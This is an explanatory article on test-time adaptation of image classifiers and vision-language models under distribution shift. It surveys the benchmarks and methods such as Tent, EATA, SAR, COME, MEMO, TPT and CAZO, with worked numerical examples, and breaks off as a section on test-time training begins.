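# Test-time adaptation under distribution shift, and whether AI systems can become more robust from disturbance

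## What is test-time adaptation, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Test-time adaptation is a set of machine-learning methods that change a trained model, or its predictions, while the model is in use. The methods learn mostly from the inputs the model receives during use, which come without correct answers. They exist because a model often does much worse on data that differ from its training data, and the difference may only become apparent after deployment. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a survey of more than 400 papers, Xiao and Snoek (2024) trace the idea to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who advised solving the problem at hand rather than a more general one. They date the current wave of work to about 2020.

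A roadside camera might sort passing vehicles into cars, trucks and buses using a classifier (a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes) trained on photographs taken in clear weather. In fog, contrast drops, outlines soften, and the classifier starts to label some trucks as buses, although a person at the roadside could still tell most of them apart. Nobody is available to label the foggy images, and the training photographs are stored on a company server, not in the camera. Test-time adaptation tries to recover some of the lost accuracy using only the foggy images.

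### Kinds of shift

The camera's problem is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Let p(x, y) be the joint probability of an input x and its correct label y. It can be factored as p(x) p(y|x) or as p(y) p(x|y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the relation between input and label, p(y|x), does not. Fog is the standard example, since a truck in fog looks different but is still a truck. In label shift, the class frequencies, p(y), change but the appearance of each class does not, as when a new bus depot raises buses from a twentieth of the traffic to a third. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. If the road authority starts counting minibuses as buses instead of cars, some of the same images will have different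 correct labels. Xiao and Snoek add a fourth kind, conditional shift, in which class frequencies stay the same but the appearance of a class changes, as it would if the bus company replaced its fleet with double-deckers.

These definitions are idealised. Thick enough fog hides the features that distinguish a truck from a bus, which changes p(y|x) too. Fog may also keep some drivers at home, which adds a label shift. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, note that real shifts often combine the two.

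Xiao and Snoek report that most adaptation methods target covariate shift. Leaving out pure concept shift makes sense because it does not change the inputs, so a stream of unlabelled inputs contains no evidence of it. For example, the camera system cannot infer the new rule about minibuses from images of minibuses alone.

### What adaptation has to work with

Test-time adaptation starts from the source model, meaning the trained model as deployed, and adapts it using unlabelled inputs as they arrive, usually without access to the training data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) calls the strict version of this problem "fully test-time adaptation" and gives three practical reasons for it. A developer may release a model without its data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit. Reprocessing the training data in the field may take too much computation. Without adaptation, the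 model may be too inaccurate to do its job.

Other ways to deal with the fog differ mainly in the data they need. The table extends a comparison by Wang and colleagues.

| Approach | Original training data | Data from the fog | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Labelled | None | Before deployment |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled | Unlabelled | In a training run that uses both sets |
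| Retraining on new labels | Not needed | Labelled | After people have labelled the new images |
| Test-time training | Labelled, and the training procedure itself changes | Unlabelled | Before deployment and again in use |
| Fully test-time adaptation | Not needed | Unlabelled | In use |

In robust training, the developer has to guess what conditions the system will face. The camera's makers would add artificial fog, noise and blur to their training photographs and hope that these cover the weather the camera encounters. This helps with some changes but not others. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, combined two methods of distorting training images and cut a standard network's error on paintings, toys and other artistic renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. But when they trained networks on North American shop fronts and tested them on French ones, error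 rates roughly doubled, and none of the distortion methods they tried helped much. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, also cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle other types.

Adaptation needs less of a guess, since it acts once the shift has arrived. In an early comparison on corrupted photographs, Wang and colleagues measured 44.0% error with adaptation, against 50.2% for a network whose developers had trained it on adversarially chosen noise. The noise-trained network kept its lead on noise, which is what one would expect. (Nothing forces a choice here. A developer can train a model robustly and then let it adapt.)

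Domain adaptation has more information to work with, because it uses the labelled training data together with the unlabelled new data, and sometimes it needs that extra information. In one hard test, a classifier trained on handwritten digits is applied to photographs of house numbers. Without adaptation, it gets 71.3% of them wrong. Two domain-adaptation methods reduced the error to 45.5% and 38.7%, while Wang and colleagues' own label-free method raised it to 79.8%. Adapting can therefore make a model worse, so every method in this field has to beat the unadapted model as a baseline.

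Retraining on new labels is the most dependable remedy and the only one in the table that can deal directly with concept shift, but it is slow. Fog, for example, can clear before anyone has collected and labelled enough foggy images.

Niu and colleagues say a system adapts only when information from new inputs changes its state, meaning something it uses again, such as its weights or a stored memory. When a language model spends longer reasoning about a hard question, they call this test-time scaling, which usually leaves the model unchanged.

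### How long a change lasts

Suppose the camera's software does adapt to a foggy image. It then has to do something with the altered model.

In the episodic setting, the model adapts to one image or one small batch, makes its prediction, and then returns to its source weights. Liang, He and Tan (2023) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* that predictions on different batches are therefore independent of one another. In the online setting, the model sees each batch once and keeps its changes, so the camera's hundredth foggy image benefits from the ninety-nine before it. The continual setting is online adaptation to a shift that keeps changing, such as fog at dawn, low sun by eight and rain in the afternoon, with no reset in between.

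A long stream of inputs provides much more evidence about the new conditions than a single image. But an episodic method discards its mistakes with each reset, whereas a bad update in a stream degrades the predictions that drive the next update. An offline method collects all the new inputs and makes several passes over them before it predicts anything. This improves the statistics but is unsuitable for a camera system that needs predictions immediately.

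The setting depends on the test protocol as well as the algorithm. The method in *Tent* updates batch by batch, and an experimenter can reset it before each new condition or let it keep adapting. The same algorithm can therefore look quite different in two papers.

### Confidence, gradient steps and normalisation

Four pieces of machinery come up in nearly every method.

A classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to one. For a camera image of a truck in clear air, it might give 0.96 for truck, 0.03 for bus and 0.01 for car. For the same truck in fog, it might give 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

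Entropy condenses such a list into one number for how spread out it is:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c.

With natural logarithms, the clear-weather list has an entropy of 0.19 and the foggy one 1.08, just below the 1.10 that three equal probabilities would give. The formula uses no labels, so entropy can be computed in the fog. For the same reason, it can mislead. If the model gives bus a probability of 0.96 when a truck is in front of the lens, the entropy is still 0.19. Entropy is useful because it tends to track error. On corrupted versions of a set of small images, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and that entropy rose as the corruption got heavier.

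A gradient step is the basic move of learning in a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, typically millions of numbers, and a loss is a single number for how badly it is doing. For each weight w, calculus gives the slope of the loss L: how fast L would rise if w rose slightly. The step then moves every weight a little way downhill,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is the step size. With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. In ordinary training the loss compares predictions with correct labels. In the fog there are none, so adaptation substitutes a proxy loss, a quantity it can compute without labels, and entropy is the best-known choice. A small enough step will lower the proxy on the images at hand. Whether it lowers the true error is another matter.

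The last piece is the normalisation layer, which sits between a network's other layers and keeps the numbers flowing through them on a common scale. It works channel by channel, a channel being one feature that the network measures across the image, say the strength of vertical edges. The layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β.

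In batch normalisation, a common type of normalisation, the deployed model uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ from its training data, and fog makes those values wrong. Suppose edge strengths averaged 10 in clear weather with a standard deviation of 4, and fog reduces the average to 6 and the standard deviation to 1. An edge of strength 7 is stronger than average in a foggy image, but the old statistics turn it into (7 − 10)/4 = −0.75, a weaker-than-average edge. Statistics from the foggy images turn it into (7 − 6)/1 = +1. Recomputing the statistics requires no labels or gradient steps. Gradient steps can tune the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the weights in the networks that Wang and colleagues adapted, so a method that tunes only these leaves nearly all the trained weights unchanged.

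### The test sets

Researchers who study image classifiers need distribution shifts that anyone can reproduce. Most of the standard ones start from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

ImageNet-C is the one that matters most for adaptation. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation images and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways:

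- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption is applied at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the set. A procedure generates the fog as random cloud-like textures, with a new one for every image. Researchers may train on other distortions but not on these, since the benchmark measures how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

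Two papers' scores on ImageNet-C are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's errors over the five severities and express the total as a percentage of the total for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is standard in this literature, scores 66 on fog, so it makes about two-thirds as many errors there as AlexNet. Much of that lead comes from its better accuracy on clean images, where it gets 23.9% wrong and AlexNet gets 43.5% wrong. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error, the newer networks were hardly more robust than AlexNet. Wang and colleagues instead report plain error, averaged over severities for ImageNet-C but at the highest severity alone for smaller images.

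Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training sets scraped from the web already contain blur and compression artefacts, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer a shift for models trained on them. ImageNet-C scores are saturating, and it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better generalisation and how much from familiarity with the corruptions. Their replacement benchmark uses six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to these models. The original corruptions are still a real shift for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet.

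Four further sets use images that nobody corrupted by algorithm.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues gathered 10,000 new photographs, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images. A later reanalysis, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, corrected for statistical bias in how the new set was created and reduced the drop to 3.6%, so the size of the shift remains open to dispute.

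ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, origami, embroidery and tattoos. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs in those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a similar dataset that contains only sketch-like images and matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale.

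ImageNet-A is a different sort of test because its makers chose the images for their difficulty. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs and discarded every one that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after filtering, and 80 of those are in the final set of 7,500 images across 200 classes. Humans classify about 90% of the set correctly, while DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, gets about 2% right. ResNet-50 scores near zero by construction, so it is an odd baseline for measuring improvement.

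### Recovering and gaining

All of these sets measure how much a shift hurts performance, and adaptation tries to reduce that loss. Some writers also hope for systems that benefit from disturbance, but the terms for these goals are easy to confuse. A robust camera classifies as well in fog as in clear air. A resilient camera does worse in fog and then recovers. An antifragile camera performs better after the fog than it did before.

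Suppose a camera's accuracy falls from 90% in clear weather to 60% in fog, and adaptation brings it back to 80%. The camera is still ten points short, and even a full return to 90% would only undo the damage. To show that the camera gained from the fog, one would have to test it in a disturbance it has not encountered, such as snow, and find that it outperforms an identical camera that spent the same days in clear weather.

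## How can a model adapt to inputs that carry no labels?

When a batch of foggy images has no labels, software can still compare the network's internal feature values with those from training, compute how confident the predictions are, and check whether the network gives the same answer for an image and for a cropped or mirrored copy. Adaptation methods use one or more of these signals to change part of the system. Xiao and Snoek sort the parts into five categories: the model's weights, the inference procedure, the normalisation, the input and, in models that accept text, the prompt.

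Every method uses its signal as a proxy for the error rate. This assumes that the signal tracks error, which is true for some streams of images but not others.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

The simplest method replaces the mean and standard deviation in each batch-normalisation layer with values computed from the new images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, as did Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*.

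Suppose one feature had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, where half the vehicles were trucks, which scored +1, and half were cars, which scored −1. Later layers learned to treat positive values as signs of a truck. Fog moves the mean to 2 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.5, so trucks now score 2.5 and cars 1.5. If the model still normalizes with the training statistics, later layers receive a positive value for every vehicle. Normalizing with the batch's own statistics returns trucks to +1 and cars to −1.

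Now a convoy passes, and the batch contains only trucks, all scoring close to 2.5. Subtracting the batch mean of 2.5 puts the average truck at 0, halfway between a truck and a car, so the layer removes the evidence for "truck" along with the effect of the fog. The standard deviation has also shrunk, so dividing by it inflates trivial differences between trucks. There is no way to tell from the batch statistics whether the weather or the traffic moved the mean.

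Small batches cause a similar problem, since a handful of images gives a poor estimate of any mean. Schneider and colleagues' remedy is to blend the two sets of statistics:

mean = N/(N + n) · μ(training) + n/(N + n) · μ(batch),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how many images the training statistics count for. With N = 16 and 16 foggy images, the blended mean is 1 and the blended variance 0.625. A truck then comes out at about 1.9 and a car at 0.6, so the layer corrects only part of the shift. In exchange, the convoy does much less damage: its trucks come out at about 1.8, which later layers still read as trucks.

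In Schneider and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 that ignored the training statistics needed about 8 images to outperform the unadapted model, and 16 to 32 images gave most of the available gain. With N = 16, a single image was enough for some improvement. Nado and colleagues got strong results from batches of 100. They also computed the statistics on the first batch of each condition and reused them for all later batches, which reduced accuracy only slightly. Reusing the statistics prevents an image's predicted label from depending on which other images share its batch, as it can in the standard method.

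The correction has to be applied throughout the network. When Nado and colleagues updated only the last normalisation layer, they got worse results than with no update, presumably because distortions from earlier layers had already compounded.

This method needs hardly any computation beyond the prediction itself. It assumes that the images in a batch share one shift, that the shift shows up in the means and variances of features, and that the batch has a normal mix of classes. When Schneider and colleagues broke the first assumption by shuffling all the corruptions together, the benefit almost vanished, with error falling only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues still saw an improvement when they mixed up to 19 corruptions, but it was in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), so the two results are compatible. If the training statistics were already right,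 replacing them only adds noise. On ImageNet-V2, where no weather or sensor has altered the images, the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell from 62.0% to 58.3%.

Some networks have no batch statistics to replace because they use layer normalisation or group normalisation, both of which compute means within a single image. Vision transformers, a newer type of network that splits an image into patches, typically use layer normalisation.

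### Minimising entropy

Tent, whose name is short for "test entropy", re-estimates the statistics and then also learns. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Freeze every weight except the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, and discard the training statistics.
2. Run a batch through the network, using the batch's own means and standard deviations, and output the predictions.
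3. Compute the entropy H of each prediction and average it over the batch.
4. Take one gradient step on the scales and shifts to lower that average.
5. Keep the new values and move on to the next batch.

The model makes its predictions for each batch before it updates, so a batch helps only the batches after it. The update adds one gradient computation per image.

Tent changes so few weights because a deployed system's weights are its only record of the training data, and a label-free signal could easily ruin them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, updating all the weights never beat the unadapted model. The best choice of weights to update depends on the distribution shift, though. When they applied a classifier trained on rendered 3D models to real photographs, updating everything except the final classification layer gave 39.6% error, against 45.6% for updating only the scales and shifts.

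A small example shows what one step does. Let the camera distinguish only trucks from buses. The network produces a raw score z, called a logit, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z) that the vehicle is a truck. For one foggy image z is 1.386, which gives p = 0.80. With two classes, the slope of the entropy is

∂H/∂z = −z · p · (1 − p) = −1.386 × 0.80 × 0.20 = −0.222.

Tent changes z indirectly, by updating the scales and shifts, but to keep the arithmetic short, this example applies the step directly to z, with step size 1. The logit rises to 1.608 and the probability to 0.833, and the entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.451.

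Whether this is an improvement depends on what was photographed. The usual measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class.

| True class | Loss before the step | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.223 | 0.183 |
| Bus | 1.609 | 1.790 |

Entropy falls by the same amount in both rows because its calculation doesn't use the true class. But the step lowers the loss by 0.040 when the prediction is right and raises it by 0.181 when the prediction is wrong, so it lowers the average loss only if more than about 82% of such predictions are right. If the predictions the camera makes with 80% confidence are right exactly 80% of the time, the step slightly raises the average loss.

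It also leaves the answer for this image unchanged, since "truck" was already ahead. Any gain in accuracy has to come through the weights that images share. An update driven by clearly visible trucks changes the same scales and shifts that the network applies to fainter ones, and its prediction for some of those changes from "bus" to "truck". Wang and colleagues found this kind of transfer when they adapted a network on one set of corrupted images and tested it on another. When the sets were the same size, the error was within 0.1 percentage points of the error after adapting on the test images themselves. They also found that re-estimated statistics made the network's internal features look more like those of clean images, while Tent instead moved them closer to those of a network tuned with the correct labels.

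Minimizing entropy can fail because a model can reach zero entropy by assigning every image to the same class with complete certainty. Nothing prevents this trivial solution when the model adapts to a single image, so Tent uses batches, where one set of scales and shifts has to work for many different images. This makes the trivial solution harder to reach, but long runs sometimes still end there.

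### Filtering out bad images

Most later work on entropy minimisation tries to keep the useful part of the training signal and limit the harm from the rest. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted noisy ImageNet-C images by entropy and ran Tent on different portions of them. Low-entropy images contributed most of the gain, and adding the highest-entropy ones made the adapted model worse.

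Their method, EATA, therefore filters images before computing any gradients. An image with entropy E gets the weight

S = 1/exp(E − E₀) if E < E₀, and 0 otherwise.

With a threshold E₀ of 0.6, EATA ignores the three-class camera's image of the truck in fog (entropy 1.08) and gives the image of the truck in clear weather (entropy 0.19) a weight of 1.51. A second filter skips images whose predictions are too similar to a running average of the predictions EATA has already learned from, on the grounds that they would produce much the same gradient. Both filters save computation because an image with zero weight needs no backward pass, which computes the gradients.

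EATA also addresses forgetting, the loss of accuracy on ordinary images after a model adapts to unusual ones. The camera has to work when the fog lifts, too. So EATA adds a penalty to the loss,

Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ°)²,

where θᵢ is an adapted weight, θᵢ° its original value, and ωᵢ its importance for ordinary images. The importance is a quantity called Fisher information, roughly the average squared slope of the log loss with respect to that weight. It normally requires labelled images. EATA uses pseudo-labels instead, and as *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) points out, it needs to compute the importances only once, before adaptation starts.

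*RDumb* (2023) reports that EATA's official code takes its ordinary images from the clean ImageNet validation set, and objects that the method was not supposed to have access to the training distribution. The objection has some force, because the EATA paper's comparison of settings marks source data as unnecessary, although its published algorithm lists such images among its inputs. In practice, whoever deploys the camera has to store some clear-weather photographs with it, though they need no labels.

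A filter based on entropy cannot catch an image that the model gets wrong with high confidence. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on heavily corrupted images and saw the size of the gradients jump, then drop to almost zero as the model began to put everything in one class. Gradient sizes vary so much between networks and between shifts that no single threshold works for removing images with large gradients. An entropy threshold is easier to set because entropy always lies between 0 and the logarithm of the number of classes, but some low-entropy images also produce large gradients.

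SAR, the method they propose, filters by entropy and then tries to make the remaining large gradients harmless. It looks for weights in a flat region of the loss, where even a large, misguided step changes the model's behaviour very little. Each update has three stages:

1. Compute the gradient g of the entropy at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, ρ · g/‖g‖, and compute the gradient again at that point.
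3. Return to the original weights and apply the second gradient to them.

Loss rises steeply around a sharp minimum, so this procedure favours flat ones. It needs two gradient computations for each image that passes the filter. SAR also restores the original weights if the average entropy falls very low, which is a symptom of failure. Niu and colleagues designed it for networks with group or layer normalisation because they found that mixed shifts, tiny batches and uneven class frequencies all bias the statistics in batch normalisation. A successor in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) keeps this procedure and adds penalties on the network's internal features, which can also collapse.

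### Leaving room for doubt

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) argue in *COME* that filtering does not fix the underlying problem, which is that Tent's objective rewards certainty about every image, including those that nobody could classify. When they ran Tent on snowy images with hand-tuned entropy thresholds, accuracy still rose briefly and then fell.

COME changes the objective by adding an "I do not know" option to the list of classes. It treats the exponential of each logit as a measure of evidence. For K classes with logits f₁ to f_K, S is the sum of these exponentials. Each class k gets a belief of (exp(f_k) − 1)/S, and the "I do not know" option gets u = K/S, which represents uncertainty. These K + 1 values sum to one, and COME minimises their entropy.

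For a clear image with logits 3, 1 and 0.5, the beliefs in truck, bus and car are 0.78, 0.07 and 0.03, and the uncertainty u is 0.12. Minimising entropy strengthens "truck", much as Tent would. For a foggy image with logits 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the beliefs are 0.15, 0.12 and 0.02, and u is 0.71. Ordinary probabilities for the same logits are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, so Tent would push towards "truck" because of a lead of four percentage points. Under COME, uncertainty already has the largest share, so the objective can improve without favouring any class.

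Networks tend to be overconfident, so u often starts out small, and entropy minimisation would shrink it further. A network can lower its entropy without any new evidence by doubling all its logits. COME prevents this by treating the length of the logit vector as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient favours changing the balance between classes but not enlarging the logits. This keeps u close to the source model's value, so the method relies on the source model being unsure about the right images. It adds almost no computation and can replace the entropy loss inside Tent or SAR.

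*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) gets its signal from images made harder to recognise. In a vision transformer, attention scores indicate which patches of an image matter most to the prediction. The method hides a growing share of those patches, creating a chain of copies from the full image to a heavily masked one. A truck with its cab hidden should be harder to recognise than a whole truck, and in the paper's measurements both error and entropy rose as the mask grew.

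The loss has two terms. A consistency term trains the prediction for each heavily masked copy to match the prediction for a less masked one, which the method holds fixed as the target. A ranking term adds a cost whenever the entropy of a less masked copy fails to be lower than that of a more masked one by a margin m:

max(0, H(less masked) − H(more masked) + m).

A model that gives the same certain answer for every input satisfies the consistency term perfectly. But its entropies are all equal, which adds a penalty of m for every pair of copies, so this collapse no longer gives the lowest possible loss. The method needs several passes through the network for each image, and it assumes that the hidden patches contain the object and not the background.

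All of these repairs still follow a single path to a single set of adapted weights, and the accuracy of those weights can depend on chance. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of DeYO, an entropy method that also filters images by how the prediction changes when their parts are rearranged. Each run adapted to the same zoom-blurred images, one at a time, and only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, differed. The final entropies were nearly identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. Five runs on one corruption cannot establish how large the spread usually is, but they show that two adapted models can have nearly the same entropy and differ by 12 points in accuracy.

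Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the normalisation weights at once, with different optimiser settings, and average their predictions. Each copy contains only the scales and shifts, so storing them takes little memory, but running them multiplies the computation. An extra term in the loss keeps the copies from converging. The version that worked best penalises copies for being sensitive to the same changes in the input. But much of the benefit comes from averaging alone. On a vision transformer that adapted to one image at a time, copies without any such term beat DeYO by 2.2 points, compared with a reported gain of 2 to 3 points for the full method in that setting.

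### Pseudo-labels and slow teachers

Another way to learn without labels is to train the model on its own predictions. The model's top class becomes the pseudo-label ŷ, which replaces the correct answer in the ordinary log loss, −log p(ŷ).

In the two-class example, the slope of the pseudo-label loss with respect to the logit is −(1 − p). At p = 0.80 that is −0.20, close to the −0.222 from entropy. The two methods differ most when the model is uncertain. At p = 0.51, the slope is only −0.01 for entropy but −0.49 for the pseudo-label loss. Because pseudo-labeling has its steepest slope on the least confident predictions, practical versions clean up the labels or weight them.

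Liang and colleagues describe several ways to reduce errors from pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions used as training labels. One method computes the average feature vector of each predicted class and relabels every image according to the nearest average. This corrects a blurred truck labelled as a bus if its features resemble those of the other trucks. Another method lets an image's nearest neighbours vote on its label. A more cautious method trains on negative statements, such as "this is not a car". When there are many classes, a class chosen at random from those other than the pseudo-label is almost never the true one, even if the pseudo-label is wrong. These methods assume that images of the same class lie close together in the network's feature space, which may not hold under a severe shift.

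A model that learns from its own labels can also chase its latest mistake. Teacher-student methods slow this loop down by keeping two copies of the network. The student learns from each batch by gradient steps, and the teacher, which supplies the labels, is a running average of the student's weights:

θ(teacher) ← m · θ(teacher) + (1 − m) · θ(student).

With m = 0.999, the teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the student's at each step. If ten bad batches push one of the student's weights off by 1.0 and later batches correct it, the teacher's weight moves by only about 0.01. Persistent errors still reach the teacher. If the student labels every foggy truck a bus for long enough, the teacher will eventually do the same.

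CoTTA, the best-known method of this type, is described by Han and colleagues as training the student to agree with the averaged teacher while restoring randomly chosen weights to their source values during adaptation. In their view, entropy methods take little compute but are unstable, while teacher-student methods are stable but take a lot of compute, because they run a second network and need many forward passes to produce reliable labels. CoTTA's cautious updates also limit its gain. On their continually changing stream, it reduced the average error by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 4.8 for Tent.

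### Many views of one image

If a camera sees only one vehicle a minute, its model may have to classify each image before a batch can be collected. MEMO adapts a model to a single image by making altered copies of the image, for example by cropping, mirroring or changing the colours. It averages the model's predicted probabilities over the copies, takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy of that average, and then classifies the original image with the updated model.

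MEMO averages the predictions before computing entropy, and this order matters. Suppose the model gives one altered copy of an input probabilities of 0.9 for truck and 0.1 for bus, and gives another copy 0.1 for truck and 0.9 for bus. Each prediction has a low entropy of 0.33, so Tent's loss would be low. Their average is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two classes. To lower it, the model has to make the predictions agree. MEMO assumes that the alterations don't change the correct class and that a model whose predictions agree is more likely to be right, although they can also agree on a wrong answer.

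MEMO normally updates all the weights. This would be risky over a long stream of images, but MEMO restores the original weights after each one. It is slow, though. In the EATA paper, Niu and colleagues list it among the methods that need several backward passes per image. The main alternative for single images is to train on a task whose labels come from the image itself, such as predicting how far software has rotated it.

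### Prompts and caches in vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text. One network turns the image into a vector, another turns phrases such as "a photo of a truck" and "a photo of a bus" into vectors, and the model picks the phrase whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. This provides two places to adapt that ordinary classifiers lack. Xiao and Snoek expect methods that don't change the weights to be especially useful for large models, which take a lot of computation to update.

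Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) changes the text prompt. The model represents the words "a photo of a" as vectors, so gradient steps can adjust them even if the result no longer corresponds to any English words. TPT takes many random crops of a single image and drops those with high-entropy predictions, since a crop of empty road doesn't help identify the truck. It averages the predictions for the remaining crops, adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of that average, classifies the image and restores the original prompt. The method is similar to MEMO, but it adjusts a few prompt vectors instead of all the weights. It still needs a backward pass through the text network for each image, and it relies on the confident crops being the ones that show the object.

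TDA, short for training-free dynamic adapter, adapts without computing gradients. It stores the vectors of past images in a small cache, together with the classes the model predicted for them. For each class it keeps only the few images whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and replaces them when more confident ones arrive. When a new image comes in, each cached image raises the model's usual score for its own predicted class in proportion to exp(−β(1 − s)), where s is the similarity between the two images' vectors and β controls how fast the influence fades as similarity falls. With β = 5, this exponential is 0.78 at a similarity of 0.95 and 0.14 at a similarity of 0.60.

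A second cache holds images about which the model was moderately unsure. TDA records which classes each of these images probably does not belong to, and lowers the scores of those classes for similar images. TDA adapts without changing the model's weights, because the caches carry information from earlier inputs to later ones. A confident but wrong prediction can therefore stay cached and influence the scores of every similar image until a more confident prediction replaces it.

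### Adapting without backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backwards through the network and needs the intermediate results from every layer it passes through. Storing these results takes far more memory than making a prediction, and a roadside camera may not have enough. Some chips can run a network forwards but don't support computing gradients.

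Zeroth-order methods estimate the slope by nudging the weights slightly in a random direction, measuring the loss, then nudging them the opposite way and measuring again. In the two-class example, raising the logit by 0.1 gives an entropy of 0.478 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.522. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives −0.22, the same slope that calculus gave, using two forward passes. This works very well with one number to adjust, but the estimate gets noisier as the number of weights grows, because a random direction reveals little about any single weight when there are thousands.

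In *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise by choosing the directions more carefully. They adjust only a small added module, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. They examined how the loss curves as the adapter's weights change and found that 20 directions accounted for more than 96% of the curvature, and that these directions shifted only slowly from step to step. Their method, CAZO, keeps a running estimate of the curvature for each weight and makes smaller nudges where the loss is steeply curved and larger ones where it is flat. They report that CAZO uses about 70% less memory than methods that use backpropagation.

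FOA and T3A avoid gradients in other ways. FOA uses an evolution strategy, which tries many random variations of a prompt for a vision transformer and concentrates its next attempts around the better ones. T3A adjusts only the final classification layer. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, T3A barely improved on the unadapted model, while FOA and CAZO gained more than ten points. Forward-only methods save memory but need extra passes, and CAZO needs two for every direction it tries. CAZO also needs someone to record the network's feature statistics on clean images before deployment, because its loss combines entropy with a term that pulls the network's feature statistics towards those recorded values.

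The table below compares the methods by what they change and what they take for granted.

| Method | What it changes | Signal | Extra cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated statistics | Means and standard deviations | Feature values in the batch | Almost none | One shared shift, normal class mix |
| Tent | The same, plus scales and shifts | Low entropy | One gradient per image | Confident predictions are mostly right |
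| EATA | As Tent | Low entropy on selected images | Fewer gradients than Tent, stored clean images | Harmful images have high entropy |
| SAR | Scales and shifts | Low entropy in a flat region | Two gradients per selected image | Flat regions absorb bad updates |
| COME | As the method it modifies | Low entropy with an "I do not know" option | Almost none | The source model is unsure about the right images |
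| Ranked entropy | Weights of a vision transformer | Agreement and entropy order across masks | Several passes per image | Masks hide the object |
| Multi-hypothesis | Several sets of scales and shifts | Low entropy, with diversity | Grows with the number of copies | The copies make different errors |
| Teacher-student | Student's weights, and slowly the teacher's | Teacher's pseudo-labels | A second network, many passes | Errors are brief and average out |
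| MEMO | All weights, then restores them | Agreement across altered copies | Many passes per image | Alterations preserve the class |
| TPT | Prompt vectors, then restores them | Agreement across confident crops | Many crops, one backward pass | Confident crops show the object |
| TDA | A cache of past images | Similarity to cached images | Very small | Confident past predictions were right |
| CAZO | A small adapter | Low entropy, match to clean statistics | Many forward passes, little memory | Clean statistics are a good target |

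## How does training on a self-made task at test time work, from image classifiers to language models?

Test-time training turns an unlabelled input into a training task whose answer the software already knows. For example, the camera's software can turn a foggy photograph upside down and train the network to recognise the rotation. The label for this task is always right, whereas Tent and its relatives learn from the network's own predictions, which may be wrong. But learning to recognise rotations may or may not make the network better at the task that matters, telling trucks from buses.

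### One encoder, two heads

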